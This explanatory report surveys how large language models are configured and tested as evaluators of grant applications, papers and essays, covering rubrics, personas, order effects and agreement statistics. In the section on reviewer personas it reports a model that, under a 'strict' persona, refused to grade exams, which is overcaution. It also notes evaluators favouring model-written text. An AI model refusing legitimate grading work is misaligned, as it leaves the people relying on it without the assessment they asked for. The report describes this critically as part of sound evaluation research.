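# Using large language models to evaluate documents: configuration, reliability and the evidence needed for deployment

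## What it means for a language model to evaluate a document

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can assess documents as well as write them. An organisation gives the model a document and a set of instructions, and the model returns a score, a verdict, comments or a mixture of these. Organisations now use models to evaluate research papers, grant applications, student essays, tenders and legal work, sometimes alongside human reviewers or before they see the work.

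Suppose a research funder receives 1,000 applications and wants three expert reviews of each. If a review takes three hours, the funder needs 9,000 hours of expert time before any panel meets. A model can process the same applications far faster. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in Britain, wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. In September 2026 it announced a trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. According to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), CRANE, a network that UKRI supports, had already used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call. After a backlash from academics, it promised to reassess them all. Triage here means using a model to decide which documents get a full human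 review.

### What goes in and what comes out

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 2,267 real applications to two British research councils and published the instructions they used. They told each model that it was an expert academic reviewer, listed the funder's criteria (the qualities to judge, such as whether the plan is feasible), and described what earns each score from 1 (flawed or unsuitable for funding) to 6 (outstanding on every criterion). The criteria and score descriptions together make up a rubric. Each request ended with the text of the application. The model had to reply with a written assessment followed by a score, using fractions if necessary. The researchers sent each application up to ten times per model, with slightly different wording each time, and averaged the scores.

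Small choices in that set-up change the result. In one funding call with 282 applications, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave an average score of 4.82 when the instructions explained the criteria at length and 4.41 when they only listed headings. If a funder set the cut-off at 4.5, the average application would be above it with the detailed instructions and below it with the headings. Whether Gemma can review grants therefore has no definite answer until the instructions, criteria, document processing and scoring rule are also fixed. This report uses "evaluator" to mean that whole configuration, including the language model.

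The most familiar form of output is a score for each document, which lets the funder rank applications straight away, but models tend to give scores that are close together. The human reviewers' scores in that same call averaged 4.27 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.81, while Gemma's scores under the long instructions had a standard deviation of 0.29. Thresholds meant for human scores therefore don't suit the model's scores, and a difference of a tenth of a point can change an application's rank a lot.

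The funder could instead show the evaluator two applications and ask which is better. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Yan's practitioner survey of the research, recommends this for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, where comparisons are more stable than scores. But 1,000 applications make 499,500 possible pairs, and the winner of a pair may still not deserve funding. The order of the two documents can also affect the choice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two very similar answers. Their remedy was to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice.

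A third option is to pass or fail the document on each criterion, such as whether an application identifies the risks to delivery. Yan favours yes/no outputs where possible, because they let the user count each kind of mistake separately. In one experiment from the survey, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, correctly passed more than 95% of the summaries that were faithful to a news article but caught only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones. An overall accuracy figure can hide this gap. If an evaluator passes 95% of 90 faithful summaries and catches 45% of 10 unfaithful ones, its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it misses more than half of the unfaithful summaries.

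(Where a correct answer exists, the evaluator can also compare the document with it. That works for a maths exam. No grant application comes with a model answer.)

A language model can also write comments on a document, and readers can easily mistake useful comments for evidence that its verdicts are accurate. An applicant who gets ten suggestions, four of them good, can use the four and ignore the rest, but can't ignore a decision to reject. Thelwall and colleagues cite an earlier study of model-written comments on six research proposals, which found some suggestions useful to reviewers but nothing good enough to replace reviewers. An evaluator could also rank applications well but write bland comments on all of them.

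Fluent explanations also make wrong verdicts harder to spot. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of models as judges, points to the high "face validity" of their output, which looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may help people judge better. The figures could also mean that the model is persuasive, and they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

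### Consistency, agreement and validity

An evaluator can be consistent without agreeing with people or being valid. For example, a funder's evaluator might give applications A, B, C and D scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 in each of ten runs. This is consistency, which means that the result holds when the evaluator runs again or when irrelevant details change. But if human reviewers put C and D at the top, the evaluator does not agree with people. And if its scores follow word count, with A the longest application and D the shortest, it also lacks validity, because the scores do not measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

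If the reviewers had also favored longer documents, the evaluator's scores would have matched theirs closely but would still have measured only length.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models responded to changes in surface features, such as length and format, and to changes in what was being assessed. Models that scored 0.945 for staying stable under surface changes scored only 0.319 for responding to the other kind. They tended to detect when a claim became broader but not when it became more certain, roughly the change from "may reduce" to "reduces", which matters when reviewing research. The researchers also tested predictors that used only the surface form of the texts. These reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in the best-known one. Some of the agreement between a model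 and people may therefore come from features that have little to do with quality.

Repeatability is even weaker evidence, because an evaluator that always picks the first document in a pair will make the same choice on every run. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model judges, found that high agreement between repeated runs often masks a severe bias towards one position.

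Comparing a model with people is difficult because people also disagree with each other. Thelwall and colleagues measured this disagreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two reviewers put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.24 between individual reviewers and 0.38 between members of the final funding panels. Panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, however, so part of their agreement may just reflect shared information. Gemma's average correlation with an individual reviewer was 0.19, which is far below 1 but close to the average between reviewers. Neither comparison shows whether Gemma or the reviewers picked the better research.

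More careful reviewing would not remove all of this disagreement. In a field with competing schools of thought, a proposal's score can depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. Reviewers are also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so a proposal gains if none of its reviewers knows the subject well. Project outcomes don't settle the matter either. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a sound vaccine idea that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Funders use the average expert score because they have nothing better. In this report, "human reference" means the human scores or decisions with which an evaluator is compared, which are not necessarily correct. Some criteria can be checked more firmly because they are matters of fact, such as whether a tender includes a required certificate. If three reviewers all overlooked the certificate,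 they would be wrong even though they agreed.

### From short answers to long documents

The habit of judging evaluators by their agreement with people took hold in 2023, with two papers about short texts. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, asked GPT-4 to rate summaries of news articles. They gave the model a definition of the task and of one criterion, such as coherence, had it write out its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5. They noticed that one digit usually dominated, often 3, which left many summaries tied. Their fix was to weight each possible score by the probability that the model assigned to it:

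score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If the model puts 10% on a 2, 60% on a 3 and 30% on a 4, the result is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2, where a plain answer would have been 3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking it 20 times. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.514, which is moderate but an improvement on the 0.474 of the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues also reported that their evaluator scored summaries written by GPT-3.5 higher than human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the human-written ones.

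The other paper, the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, produced the figure that people still quote. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. A funder's hard decisions are mostly between closely matched applications. The paper also cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

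A grant application or research paper is harder to evaluate than a chatbot answer, which fits on a screen and which a graduate student can mostly judge by reading it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) lists difficulties such as specialist terms, subtle wording, and tables, images and diagrams that software often handles badly. An organisation's policies may also restrict it to models that can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In the British grant study, confidentiality rules kept the work inside a secure system cut off from the internet, which ruled out commercial models. Most of the applications arrived as PDFs that the researchers had to convert to plain text. The researchers also received only two sections of each application, so the evaluator was told to judge the team and the budget without the pages that described them.

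Giving the model more of the document may not improve its evaluation. Thelwall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sandström and Thelwall on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, in which Gemma's rank correlation with the experts was 0.33 from titles and summaries alone and 0.24 from the full texts. The sample is small, so the drop could be noise. A reviewer also needs some information that isn't in the document, such as what others have published, to judge whether an idea is new.

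### DocuEval

The *DOCUEVAL* paper describes a tool that tries to make all these choices explicit. Its makers work at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In its own slides, CSIRO (2025) presents its document-evaluation work as a way to review large volumes of papers or funding proposals against a rubric, with human oversight. Zhang and colleagues have four uses in mind:

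- assessing documents against set criteria, as with grant proposals;
- checking that a finished document conforms to a style manual or policy;
- condensing a large collection, such as responses to a public consultation, into one structured summary;
- scanning incoming material, such as media reports or incident logs, for issues that need attention.

Only the first two amount to evaluation in the sense used so far, since they end in a judgment on a particular document.

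DocuEval lets the user set four main things: the reviewer's role, the criteria, the reasoning strategy and the assessment style, which is either numerical or narrative. The user can build the role from a documented account of good reviewing instead of a line like "act like a harsh reviewer". The user can supply the criteria directly or have the tool extract them from a guidance document. The reasoning strategy includes whether the model explains itself before or after giving a score. DocuEval assesses each criterion separately, which limits how much text the model must handle at once, and then combines the results by a simple or weighted average. The weights can change the overall score even when the model's assessments stay the same. Scores of 5 for novelty, 2 for rigour and 4 on three other criteria average 3.8, but the same paper gets 4.1 if novelty counts three times as much as each of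 the others.

DocuEval logs every run along with its configuration, so a user can change one setting, run the same documents again and compare the output. Keeping only old versions of the prompt would not be enough, because the same prompt can produce different output on different days.

The tool's most interesting feature is that reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the model's. The tool then shows the two side by side, with the passages the model cited for each criterion. This order seems wise, given how many people in the MT-Bench study were willing to change their judgement after seeing GPT-4's. Although the paper doesn't emphasise it, the rule also keeps the human scores independent of the model's, so an organisation can use them later as a human reference.

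Zhang and colleagues say that DocuEval addresses how to determine whether evaluators are "good enough" for deployment. Their published test was a walk-through with a single paper, *Agent Taxonomy*, set up as a submission to a software engineering conference. They loaded the conference's five review criteria, took the reviewer role from a publisher's advice on writing reviews, told the model to reason before scoring, and gave novelty extra weight. They do not report what score the paper got, what human reviewers thought of it, or any accuracy figure. DocuEval could help an organisation run the comparison needed to determine whether an evaluator is good enough, but their paper does not include one.

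## Writing the criteria and preparing the document

Before an organisation can run a tool like DocuEval, it has to write the evaluation criteria and convert each document into a format the model can read. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the tool still returns a score.

### Converting the file

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which column a number belongs to. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had this problem when it used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write extra reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 conference. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), GPT-5 misread equations and tables in early tests when it had only the PDF. The organisers therefore used a second model to convert each paper into text with properly coded equations and tables. They gave GPT-5 both versions, but some misreadings remained.

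Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, tested 44 conversion set-ups on 4,317 pages. The best scored 90.1 out of 100 overall, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best general-purpose model, scored 85.7. Scores for charts ran from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several tools describe a chart by default instead of extracting its numbers. (The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first.)

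People often check a conversion by measuring how similar it is to the correct text, but this can miss the errors that matter most. On one page, a tool from Mistral invented a table of percentages, and its output still scored 98.6 on an older measure, the same as a correct conversion. A wrong digit in a budget also barely changes the similarity score of a long page. A funder is better off picking some applications with tables and charts and comparing the numbers by hand. If the evaluator reports that a budget doesn't add up, someone should check the original PDF before blaming the applicant.

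### Whole document or selected parts

GPT-5 could take in 400,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so AAAI could give it whole papers. When a document is too long for the model, the usual alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the document for passages related to a criterion and gives the model only those.

Retrieval works well for questions whose answer is in one place, such as whether a tender includes a certificate number, but much less well for finding what a document leaves out. If a search for "sample size" returns nothing, the proposal may not give one, or it may contain the sentence "we will recruit 200 pupils", which the search missed.

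Omissions are common, and models are bad at finding them even with the full text. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI agents criticised real software design proposals, and other models checked whether the criticisms matched those that expert reviewers had made at the time. Omissions made up 58% of the problems the experts had raised. The agents found 22.8% of these omissions on average, a lower rate than for ambiguities, inconsistencies or designs that wouldn't work.

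Giving the evaluator the whole document is the safer default unless a test on the organisation's own documents shows that a shorter version works better, as summaries did when Gemma ranked the Swedish proposals. If some pages must be left out, the criteria that depend on them should be removed too. Otherwise the evaluator will score a budget it was not given, as in the British grant study.

### One overall score or several

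A rater using a holistic rubric gives one overall score, while a rater using an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on almost 40,000 student essays from three collections. Human raters had given each essay in one collection a single score and scored those in the other two on three or six traits, such as organisation and grammar. The models received either the full rubric or a short prompt with little more than the scale and the names of any traits.

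The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the five:

| What the model scored | QWK, short prompt | QWK, full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
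| Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

The full rubric helped with overall scores but mostly hurt with separate trait scores. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits give the model too many competing instructions, but they didn't test that explanation. The table can't show that overall scores are better than separate ones, because each row comes from different essays, students and raters. All five models are well behind the best available now.

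With the short prompt, Llama scored grammar about one point lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. An overall score would have hidden this difference between criteria. The writers were learning English, and the human raters may have made allowances for that, but the prompt didn't mention it. A rubric should therefore state who wrote the document and what standard applies to them.

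Better evidence supports giving each criterion its own request. AAAI's system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and then merged the findings into one review. To test the system, the researchers had a model insert 783 errors into copies of 120 published papers. Reviews from a single general prompt caught 42.9% of the errors, while the stage aimed at the relevant criterion caught 61.4%.

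Some of that gain may come from extra computation, or from the tools that let three of the stages run code or search the web. But the largest gain was for errors in a paper's story, from 35% to 67%, and that stage had neither tool. Merging the findings also lost some of them. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors aimed at it, while the final review mentioned only 45%. An organisation that splits the work should keep the findings on each criterion as well as the summary. (AAAI's system gave no scores, so the test shows only that splitting helps a model find flaws.)

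### Yes-or-no checks

*SLR-Eval* uses 1,726 yes-or-no criteria instead of a scale. Each one tests a single point, makes sense on its own and states which near misses earn no credit. Models drafted the criteria from the experts' discussions. Two researchers then reviewed all 1,709 drafts and changed or removed 412 (24%). One draft, for instance, required a feature that the experts had only suggested. An organisation that has a model turn its guidance into criteria should expect to do similar editing.

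Two people independently answered 852 of these yes-or-no questions and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single model judgment agreed with a person on 89.9%. But most of the answers were no, so always answering no would have matched the first person 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.75 between the two people and 0.74 between a model and a person.

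The models were also stricter than the people. Both people agreed on 763 answers, and the majority of nine model judgments differed from theirs on 32 of these. In all 32, the models refused credit that both people gave. The published percentages imply that both people gave credit about 211 times, so the models refused roughly 15% of the points that both had accepted. This may be because the models' instructions gave no credit for partial coverage.

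These figures suggest that models and people interpret a criterion in much the same way when it is as specific as whether one text makes a point listed in another. That is much easier to judge than whether a research plan will work, so the figures don't show that a model can judge a grant application as well as a person can.

### Turning a vague quality into evidence

Few funders have criteria that specific. They ask for "rigour" or "excellence", and each reviewer decides what that means. Test designers deal with the same problem through a method called evidence-centred design, which has them settle several things before anyone scores anything:

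- **The claim.** What is the score a claim about, and what lies outside it? If the criterion is how well a student develops ideas, the rubric has to say whether bad grammar counts.
- **The evidence.** Which features that a reader can point to in the text justify each score?
- **The task.** What did the instructions ask the writer to do? Close paraphrase of a source may be fine in an essay that explains the source, but not in one that should argue a position.

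The designers then write out why this evidence supports this claim, and what else could explain it, such as the length of the answer.

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, built prompts this way for scoring stories by American students in Grades 6, 7 and 8. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to score 500 stories from each grade on a scale of 0 to 4. The ordinary prompt contained the rubric and five scored examples. The redesigned prompt also set out the claim, the evidence and the task, and told the model to check each story's length, look for copying and report the evidence it found. If a story was close to the boundary between two scores, the model had to explain why the neighbouring score fitted less well.

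With examples in the prompt, the redesign raised agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), from 0.700 to 0.814 in Grade 6, from 0.691 to 0.845 in Grade 7 and from 0.710 to 0.886 in Grade 8. In Grade 8, the share of scores that exactly matched the human score rose from 53% to 79%. The redesign helped less without examples, raising QWK from 0.626 to 0.679 in Grade 6. Two trained human raters agreed with each other more closely than the model agreed with human scores, with QWK between 0.94 and 0.96.

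It isn't clear which part of the redesign caused the improvement. The two Grade 6 prompts used the same five example stories with the same scores, but the redesigned one also explained the evidence behind each score. Those explanations may account for most of the improvement, but Xiong and colleagues didn't try adding them to the ordinary prompt. An organisation with a few past documents and agreed scores could test this with little effort.

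The same model had done badly in the study by Kucia and colleagues, where it reached only 0.299 on overall essay scores with the full rubric. The two studies used different essays and scales, so their results aren't directly comparable, but neither is enough on its own to rule a model in or out.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder asks "Is the method sound?" about a proposal to test whether a tutoring programme improves children's reading. A reviewer could answer yes or no for a dozen reasons. The funder could instead ask about four things that a reader can find in the text:

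| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | No comparison group | A comparison group, but no account of who goes into which group | A comparison group and a way of making the groups similar, such as a lottery |
| Sample size | No number of pupils | A number with no calculation behind it | A number and a calculation of the smallest effect the study could detect |
| Outcome | No named reading test | A named test, but no date or no main result | A named test, its date and the main result |
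| Missing pupils | No mention of pupils who drop out | A mention, but no plan for the analysis | A plan for how the analysis will treat them |

The instructions should require a quotation for every score of 1 or 2, so that a reviewer can check the score. They should also list likely near misses, such as "We will use robust statistical methods", which earns no points.

Proposal A scores 2, 0, 2 and 2 on these criteria, in the order of the table, and Proposal B scores 1, 2, 1 and 1. With equal weights, A gets 6 of 8 points (75%) and B gets 5 of 8 (62.5%). If the funder counts sample size three times, the maximum becomes 12 points. A then gets 6 of 12 (50%), and B gets 1 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 9 of 12 (75%). B now ranks above A, and a cut-off of 60% would now reject A.

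*SLR-Eval* gives each criterion and group of criteria a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Switching to equal weights hardly changed the ranking of the 23 agents (the rank correlation was 0.993), but each agent's result was an average over 58 proposals, which smooths out the effect of the weights on individual proposals. The weights could matter more to a funder, which decides on one proposal at a time, so the funder should choose them before seeing any scores.

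Averaging also lets strong scores make up for a fatal flaw. Doulcet and colleagues avoid this in their conversion test by calculating a cap that falls with each serious error, then taking the lower of the score and the cap. The funder could similarly cap the overall score at 50% for any proposal that gets a 0 on a criterion. Proposal A would then get 50% even with equal weights.

The four criteria are easier to check than "Is the method sound?", partly because they cover less. A proposal could earn full marks for sample size with a calculation that assumes an unrealistically large effect. The funder could add a criterion on whether the assumed effect is realistic, but judging that takes knowledge of earlier studies, and reviewers will probably agree on it less often.

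### Earlier scores and other documents in the prompt

A funder might want to include a first reviewer's score in the prompt as a guide. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested the effect of such an "anchor" on reviews of 98 health-research publications that specialists at a British university had already scored from 1 to 4.

The researchers tested whether the models copied the anchor by supplying each score from 1 to 4 in turn. The final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the anchor and always gave a publication the same score would have matched 25% of the time, so there was little copying. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, which means the anchor still influenced the scores somewhat.

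They then compared reviews written with and without access to the specialists' own score. Supplying the score raised accuracy in all seven set-ups, for example from 64% to 84% with Llama 3.1 405B. A funder couldn't count on that gain, because it doesn't know the right score in advance.

The anchor also changed the reasons the models gave. When it corrected a score that had been too low, the review clearly shifted towards strengths and away from weaknesses. When it corrected one that had been too high, the review mentioned novelty and world-leading work less. Yet these reviews still covered only about 24% of the weaknesses that the specialists had raised, against 20% when the score stayed too high. The models had mostly reached the right score without the specialists' reasons for it. The exact percentages are uncertain because other models labelled the reviews and the researchers didn't check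 the labels against expert coding. But if an evaluator has seen a reviewer's score, its agreement with that reviewer isn't independent support for the score.

A document's score can also depend on the other documents in the prompt and their order, because the model bases each score on everything in the prompt. Scoring several documents together is cheaper, though, since the model reads the instructions only once. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 search results, 20 to a prompt, and kept those above a cut-off. They repeated this with the results in ten random orders and measured the overlap between pairs of kept sets, calculated as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either.

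The average overlap was 0.439 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 0.707 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An overlap of 0.439 means that if each order kept ten documents, about six would be in both. Five versions of Qwen3-4B trained for the task had average overlaps from 0.656 to 0.835 but ranked the results almost equally well, so a test of ranking quality alone would not have shown the difference.

Using the same order every time would make the results repeatable, but they would still depend on that order. Averaging over ten orders raised the small model's overlap to 0.707, but took ten times as much computation. Scoring each document alone removes the order effect. On search results, a model trained to score documents individually did about as well as the best model trained on batches. The study did not include grant applications, which are far longer than search results, so the size of the order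 effect on them is unknown. But an applicant who lost out because of their application's position in the batch would have good grounds for complaint, and scoring one application per prompt prevents this.

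## Assigning reviewer personas

Besides giving the model criteria, an organisation can tell it what kind of reviewer to be. Researchers call this instruction a persona. It can be a few words, such as "act as a strict reviewer", or a page of guidance. Personas try to change different things:

- severity, or how much it takes to earn a high score;
- focus, such as theory, experiments or clear writing;
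- claimed expertise, such as a job, a degree or a field;
- simulated background knowledge, where the system hides some evidence from the model to imitate a person who hasn't read everything.

Hiding evidence changes the information that the model works from. The others change only the wording of the prompt.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

A strict persona is worth using only if it does more than lower every score by the same amount. A uniform reduction would leave the ranking unchanged, and a funder could get the same result by raising the cut-off, which is easier to explain to applicants.

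In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave six personas to five small models that had to decide whether answers to maths, science and general questions were correct. The prompt included the right answer, and each model made 64,824 judgments with each persona. The lenient persona, an instruction to give partial credit and forgive errors, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6% but barely changed that of Qwen3-14B, which went from 89.5% to 89.4%. The strict persona reduced accuracy most in Phi-4-mini, from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned at length but only from 88.2% to 86.9% when it gave a quick verdict. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the persona more chances to affect the verdict.

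They conclude that well-trained judges resist personas. That may be true of marking against an answer key, which leaves little room to be strict, but a grant reviewer has much more when deciding whether a plan is "feasible".

Accuracy can also stay stable while severity changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 set-ups whose accuracy in judging answers ranged from 92.7 to 98.3%. On one group of questions, the errors were all false passes in some set-ups and all false fails in others. More detailed prompts made nine of the ten models stricter, so a long persona might lower scores even without an instruction to be strict.

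A strict persona can also stop the evaluator from grading. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, Mistral Small 24B had an average error of 3.66 with a neutral persona, 4.76 with a lenient one and 26.03 with a strict one. Under the strict persona, every wrong mark was too low, and the researchers classed the model's behaviour as refusal instead of grading. In a smaller test with a different strict set-up, the same model graded normally, with an average error of 3.13. Someone who saw only the average marks could easily have mistaken the refusals for strict grading.

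### ReviewerToo

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 personas on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. GPT-OSS-120B wrote all the reviews. It received each paper with the conference's reviewer guidelines and a summary of related research, and had to support its judgments with evidence from the paper or the summary. Each review ended with a recommendation, which the researchers compared with the conference's decision to accept or reject the paper.

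They also combined the reviews, mainly by majority vote or by using the model again as a "metareviewer" that read the reviews and made its own decision. Separately, another model compared pairs of reviews for qualities such as depth and helpfulness, and these comparisons gave each type of reviewer a chess-style rating that started at 1,000.

| Reviewer | Main concern | Correct decisions | Rating of the review text |
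|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Logic and coherence of the core ideas | 71.9% | 1463 |
| Default | Balanced use of the guidelines | 70.6% | 1136 |
| Pedagogical | Clear explanation | 70.3% | 1256 |
| Empiricist | Data, comparisons and statistics | 67.6% | 1558 |
| Critical | Finding flaws | 53.6% | 423 |
| Permissive | Strengths and potential | 46.8% | 880 |
| Majority vote of all personas | – | 75.1% | – |
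| Metareviewer reading all personas | – | 81.8% | 1657 |
| Average human | – | 83.9% | 540 |

The critical and permissive personas were almost useless for deciding which papers to accept. The sample had 893 accepted papers and 1,070 rejected or withdrawn ones, so rejecting every paper would have been right 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than the critical persona was. The permissive persona was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for accepting every paper.

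The best single persona, the theorist, beat the neutral default by only 1.3 percentage points, or about 26 papers. If the two disagreed on 400 papers, for example, the theorist would have been right on 213 of them and the default on 187. Tossing a fair coin 400 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The theorist also had the highest score among many personas, and when scores are close, the top one is usually partly due to luck. An organisation that picked the theorist on this evidence might get no benefit on its next batch of papers.

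The empiricist wrote the best-rated reviews of any single persona but made worse decisions than the default. Human reviewers' text was rated poorly, but their decisions were the most accurate. A model rated the text and may have been biased toward model-written reviews. A persona that makes comments more useful to authors can therefore still be a bad choice for deciding which papers to accept.

#### Where the improvement came from

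The full metareviewer improved on the default by 11.2 points. Most of this improvement came from combining reviews, with the majority vote adding 3.2 points and the metareviewer another 6.7. Choosing the best persona accounts for the other 1.3 points.

It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the different personas. Sahu and colleagues didn't compare their panel with an equally large panel of default reviewers, so the gain might reflect having more reviews. The metareviewer also checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and discarded unsupported ones, which might have helped just as much if every review had come from the default persona.

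Some ways of combining the reviews also failed. Averaging all the personas' recommendations gave 64.8% accuracy, below the default alone. A metareviewer that read only the top three personas reached 74.8%, but this fell to 61.2% when the researchers added what they call the "base" to those three. Because an extra input lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, the full panel's 81.8% may depend on details that another organisation wouldn't reproduce.

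#### The comparison with human reviewers

The human figure of 83.9% is inflated because the reviewers helped make the decisions that the study used as the right answers. For example, suppose three reviewers each toss a coin instead of reading the paper, and the majority decides. Each reviewer is outvoted only when the other two both get the opposite result, which happens a quarter of the time, so each would be counted as right 75% of the time.

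ICLR's process is less mechanical, since a senior reviewer can overrule the others. In one of ReviewerToo's examples, every human reviewer had favoured a paper that the conference then rejected. But the AI reviewers had no influence on any decision, so the gap of 2.1 points doesn't show whether people or the metareviewer judge papers better. Decisions also reflect discussion among reviewers and the number of papers that the conference can take, as *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) points out about the following year's conference, so predicting them is a different task from recognising good research.

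The sample also probably made the task easier than it would be at the real conference, because it contained a larger share of strong papers, which are easier to tell apart from rejected ones. Sahu and colleagues included all the papers that ICLR had chosen for talks or highlighted as "spotlights", but fewer than a tenth of those accepted only as posters. Talks and spotlights made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample, against 16% at the conference. The 71.9% figure is also much less impressive than it first appears, because rejecting all 11,672 submissions would have been right 68.2% of the time.

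### Character sketches and theory-grounded roles

Most of these personas are character sketches a line or two long. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) used six of them, including a "bluffer" who sounds confident after reading only part of the paper and a "skimmer" who makes little effort. Such sketches are useful for simulating how a group of human reviewers behaves, but less obviously useful for judging documents, which requires careful reading.

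For the reading proposal in the previous section, a sketch might be:

> You are a tough, sceptical professor with 30 years of experience. You are very hard to impress.

A theory-grounded role, like the one in the DocuEval walk-through, starts from a documented account of good reviewing. It might be:

> You are reviewing a proposal to test a reading programme. First state what the applicants expect to find. For each criterion, quote the relevant passage before you judge it. For each weakness, say whether it would make the results unreliable or whether the applicants could fix it before they start. Do not penalise a method just because you would have chosen another. If your judgment depends on earlier research that you have not been given, say so.

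With the longer role, the model has specific things to do, and a reader can check whether it did them, for example by looking for the quotations. A reader can't tell whether the model was "hard to impress".

There is only indirect evidence that such roles work better. ReviewerToo comes closest to a test. Sahu and colleagues ran three personas with and without ICLR's guidelines, which are a documented account of good reviewing. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected papers. The guidelines raised the theorist's F1 from 67.4 to 69.9, but lowered the pedagogical persona's from 75.5 to 70.5 and the empiricist's from 69.1 to 64.8.

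Sahu and colleagues write that removing the instructions systematically reduces performance, but their figures show this only for the theorist. The pedagogical persona without the guidelines beat every single persona in the main results, where the best F1 was 71.9. The empiricist's F1 is 65.3 in the main results but 70.7 in this experiment, for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of about five points may not mean much.

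The other relevant experiment, *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared the original prompt with one that gave the model a structure for evaluating the paper and one that only told it to sound like a human reviewer. Reviews were scored for specificity, based on their references to the paper's content. The structured prompt scored 47.4, the original prompt 15.0 and the style prompt 7.2. The structured reviews also made more usable suggestions.

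Some of this result follows from the instructions. The structured prompt required every weakness to point to a section, table or other detail, while the style prompt included an instruction not to force such references. The structured prompt scored 0.50 on faithfulness, which measures whether evidence supports the review's claims, against 0.56 for the original prompt and 0.77 for the style prompt. Vague claims may be easier to support, but the structured prompt's drop below the original suggests that a model told to cite something specific for every point may cite things that don't support the point.

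Xiong and colleagues' redesigned prompts for scoring stories, described in the previous section, also rely more on detailed instructions than on a character. None of these studies directly compares a theory-grounded role with a sketch on the same documents. For now, the best reason to use the longer role is that people can check whether the model followed it.

### Claiming expertise

Telling a model that it is a professor doesn't give it new knowledge. The instruction might lead the model to use different parts of its existing knowledge, or it might only change how leniently the model scores documents.

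PeerCheck asked three models to review machine learning papers as an undergraduate, a PhD student, a professor and an industry expert, and measured how often each model gave a paper 8 out of 10 ("accept, good paper"). Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this score 57.7% more often as a PhD student than under the control prompt, and 53.5% more often as a professor. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, as an industry expert. No role raised DeepSeek-V3's rate by more than 20.5%.

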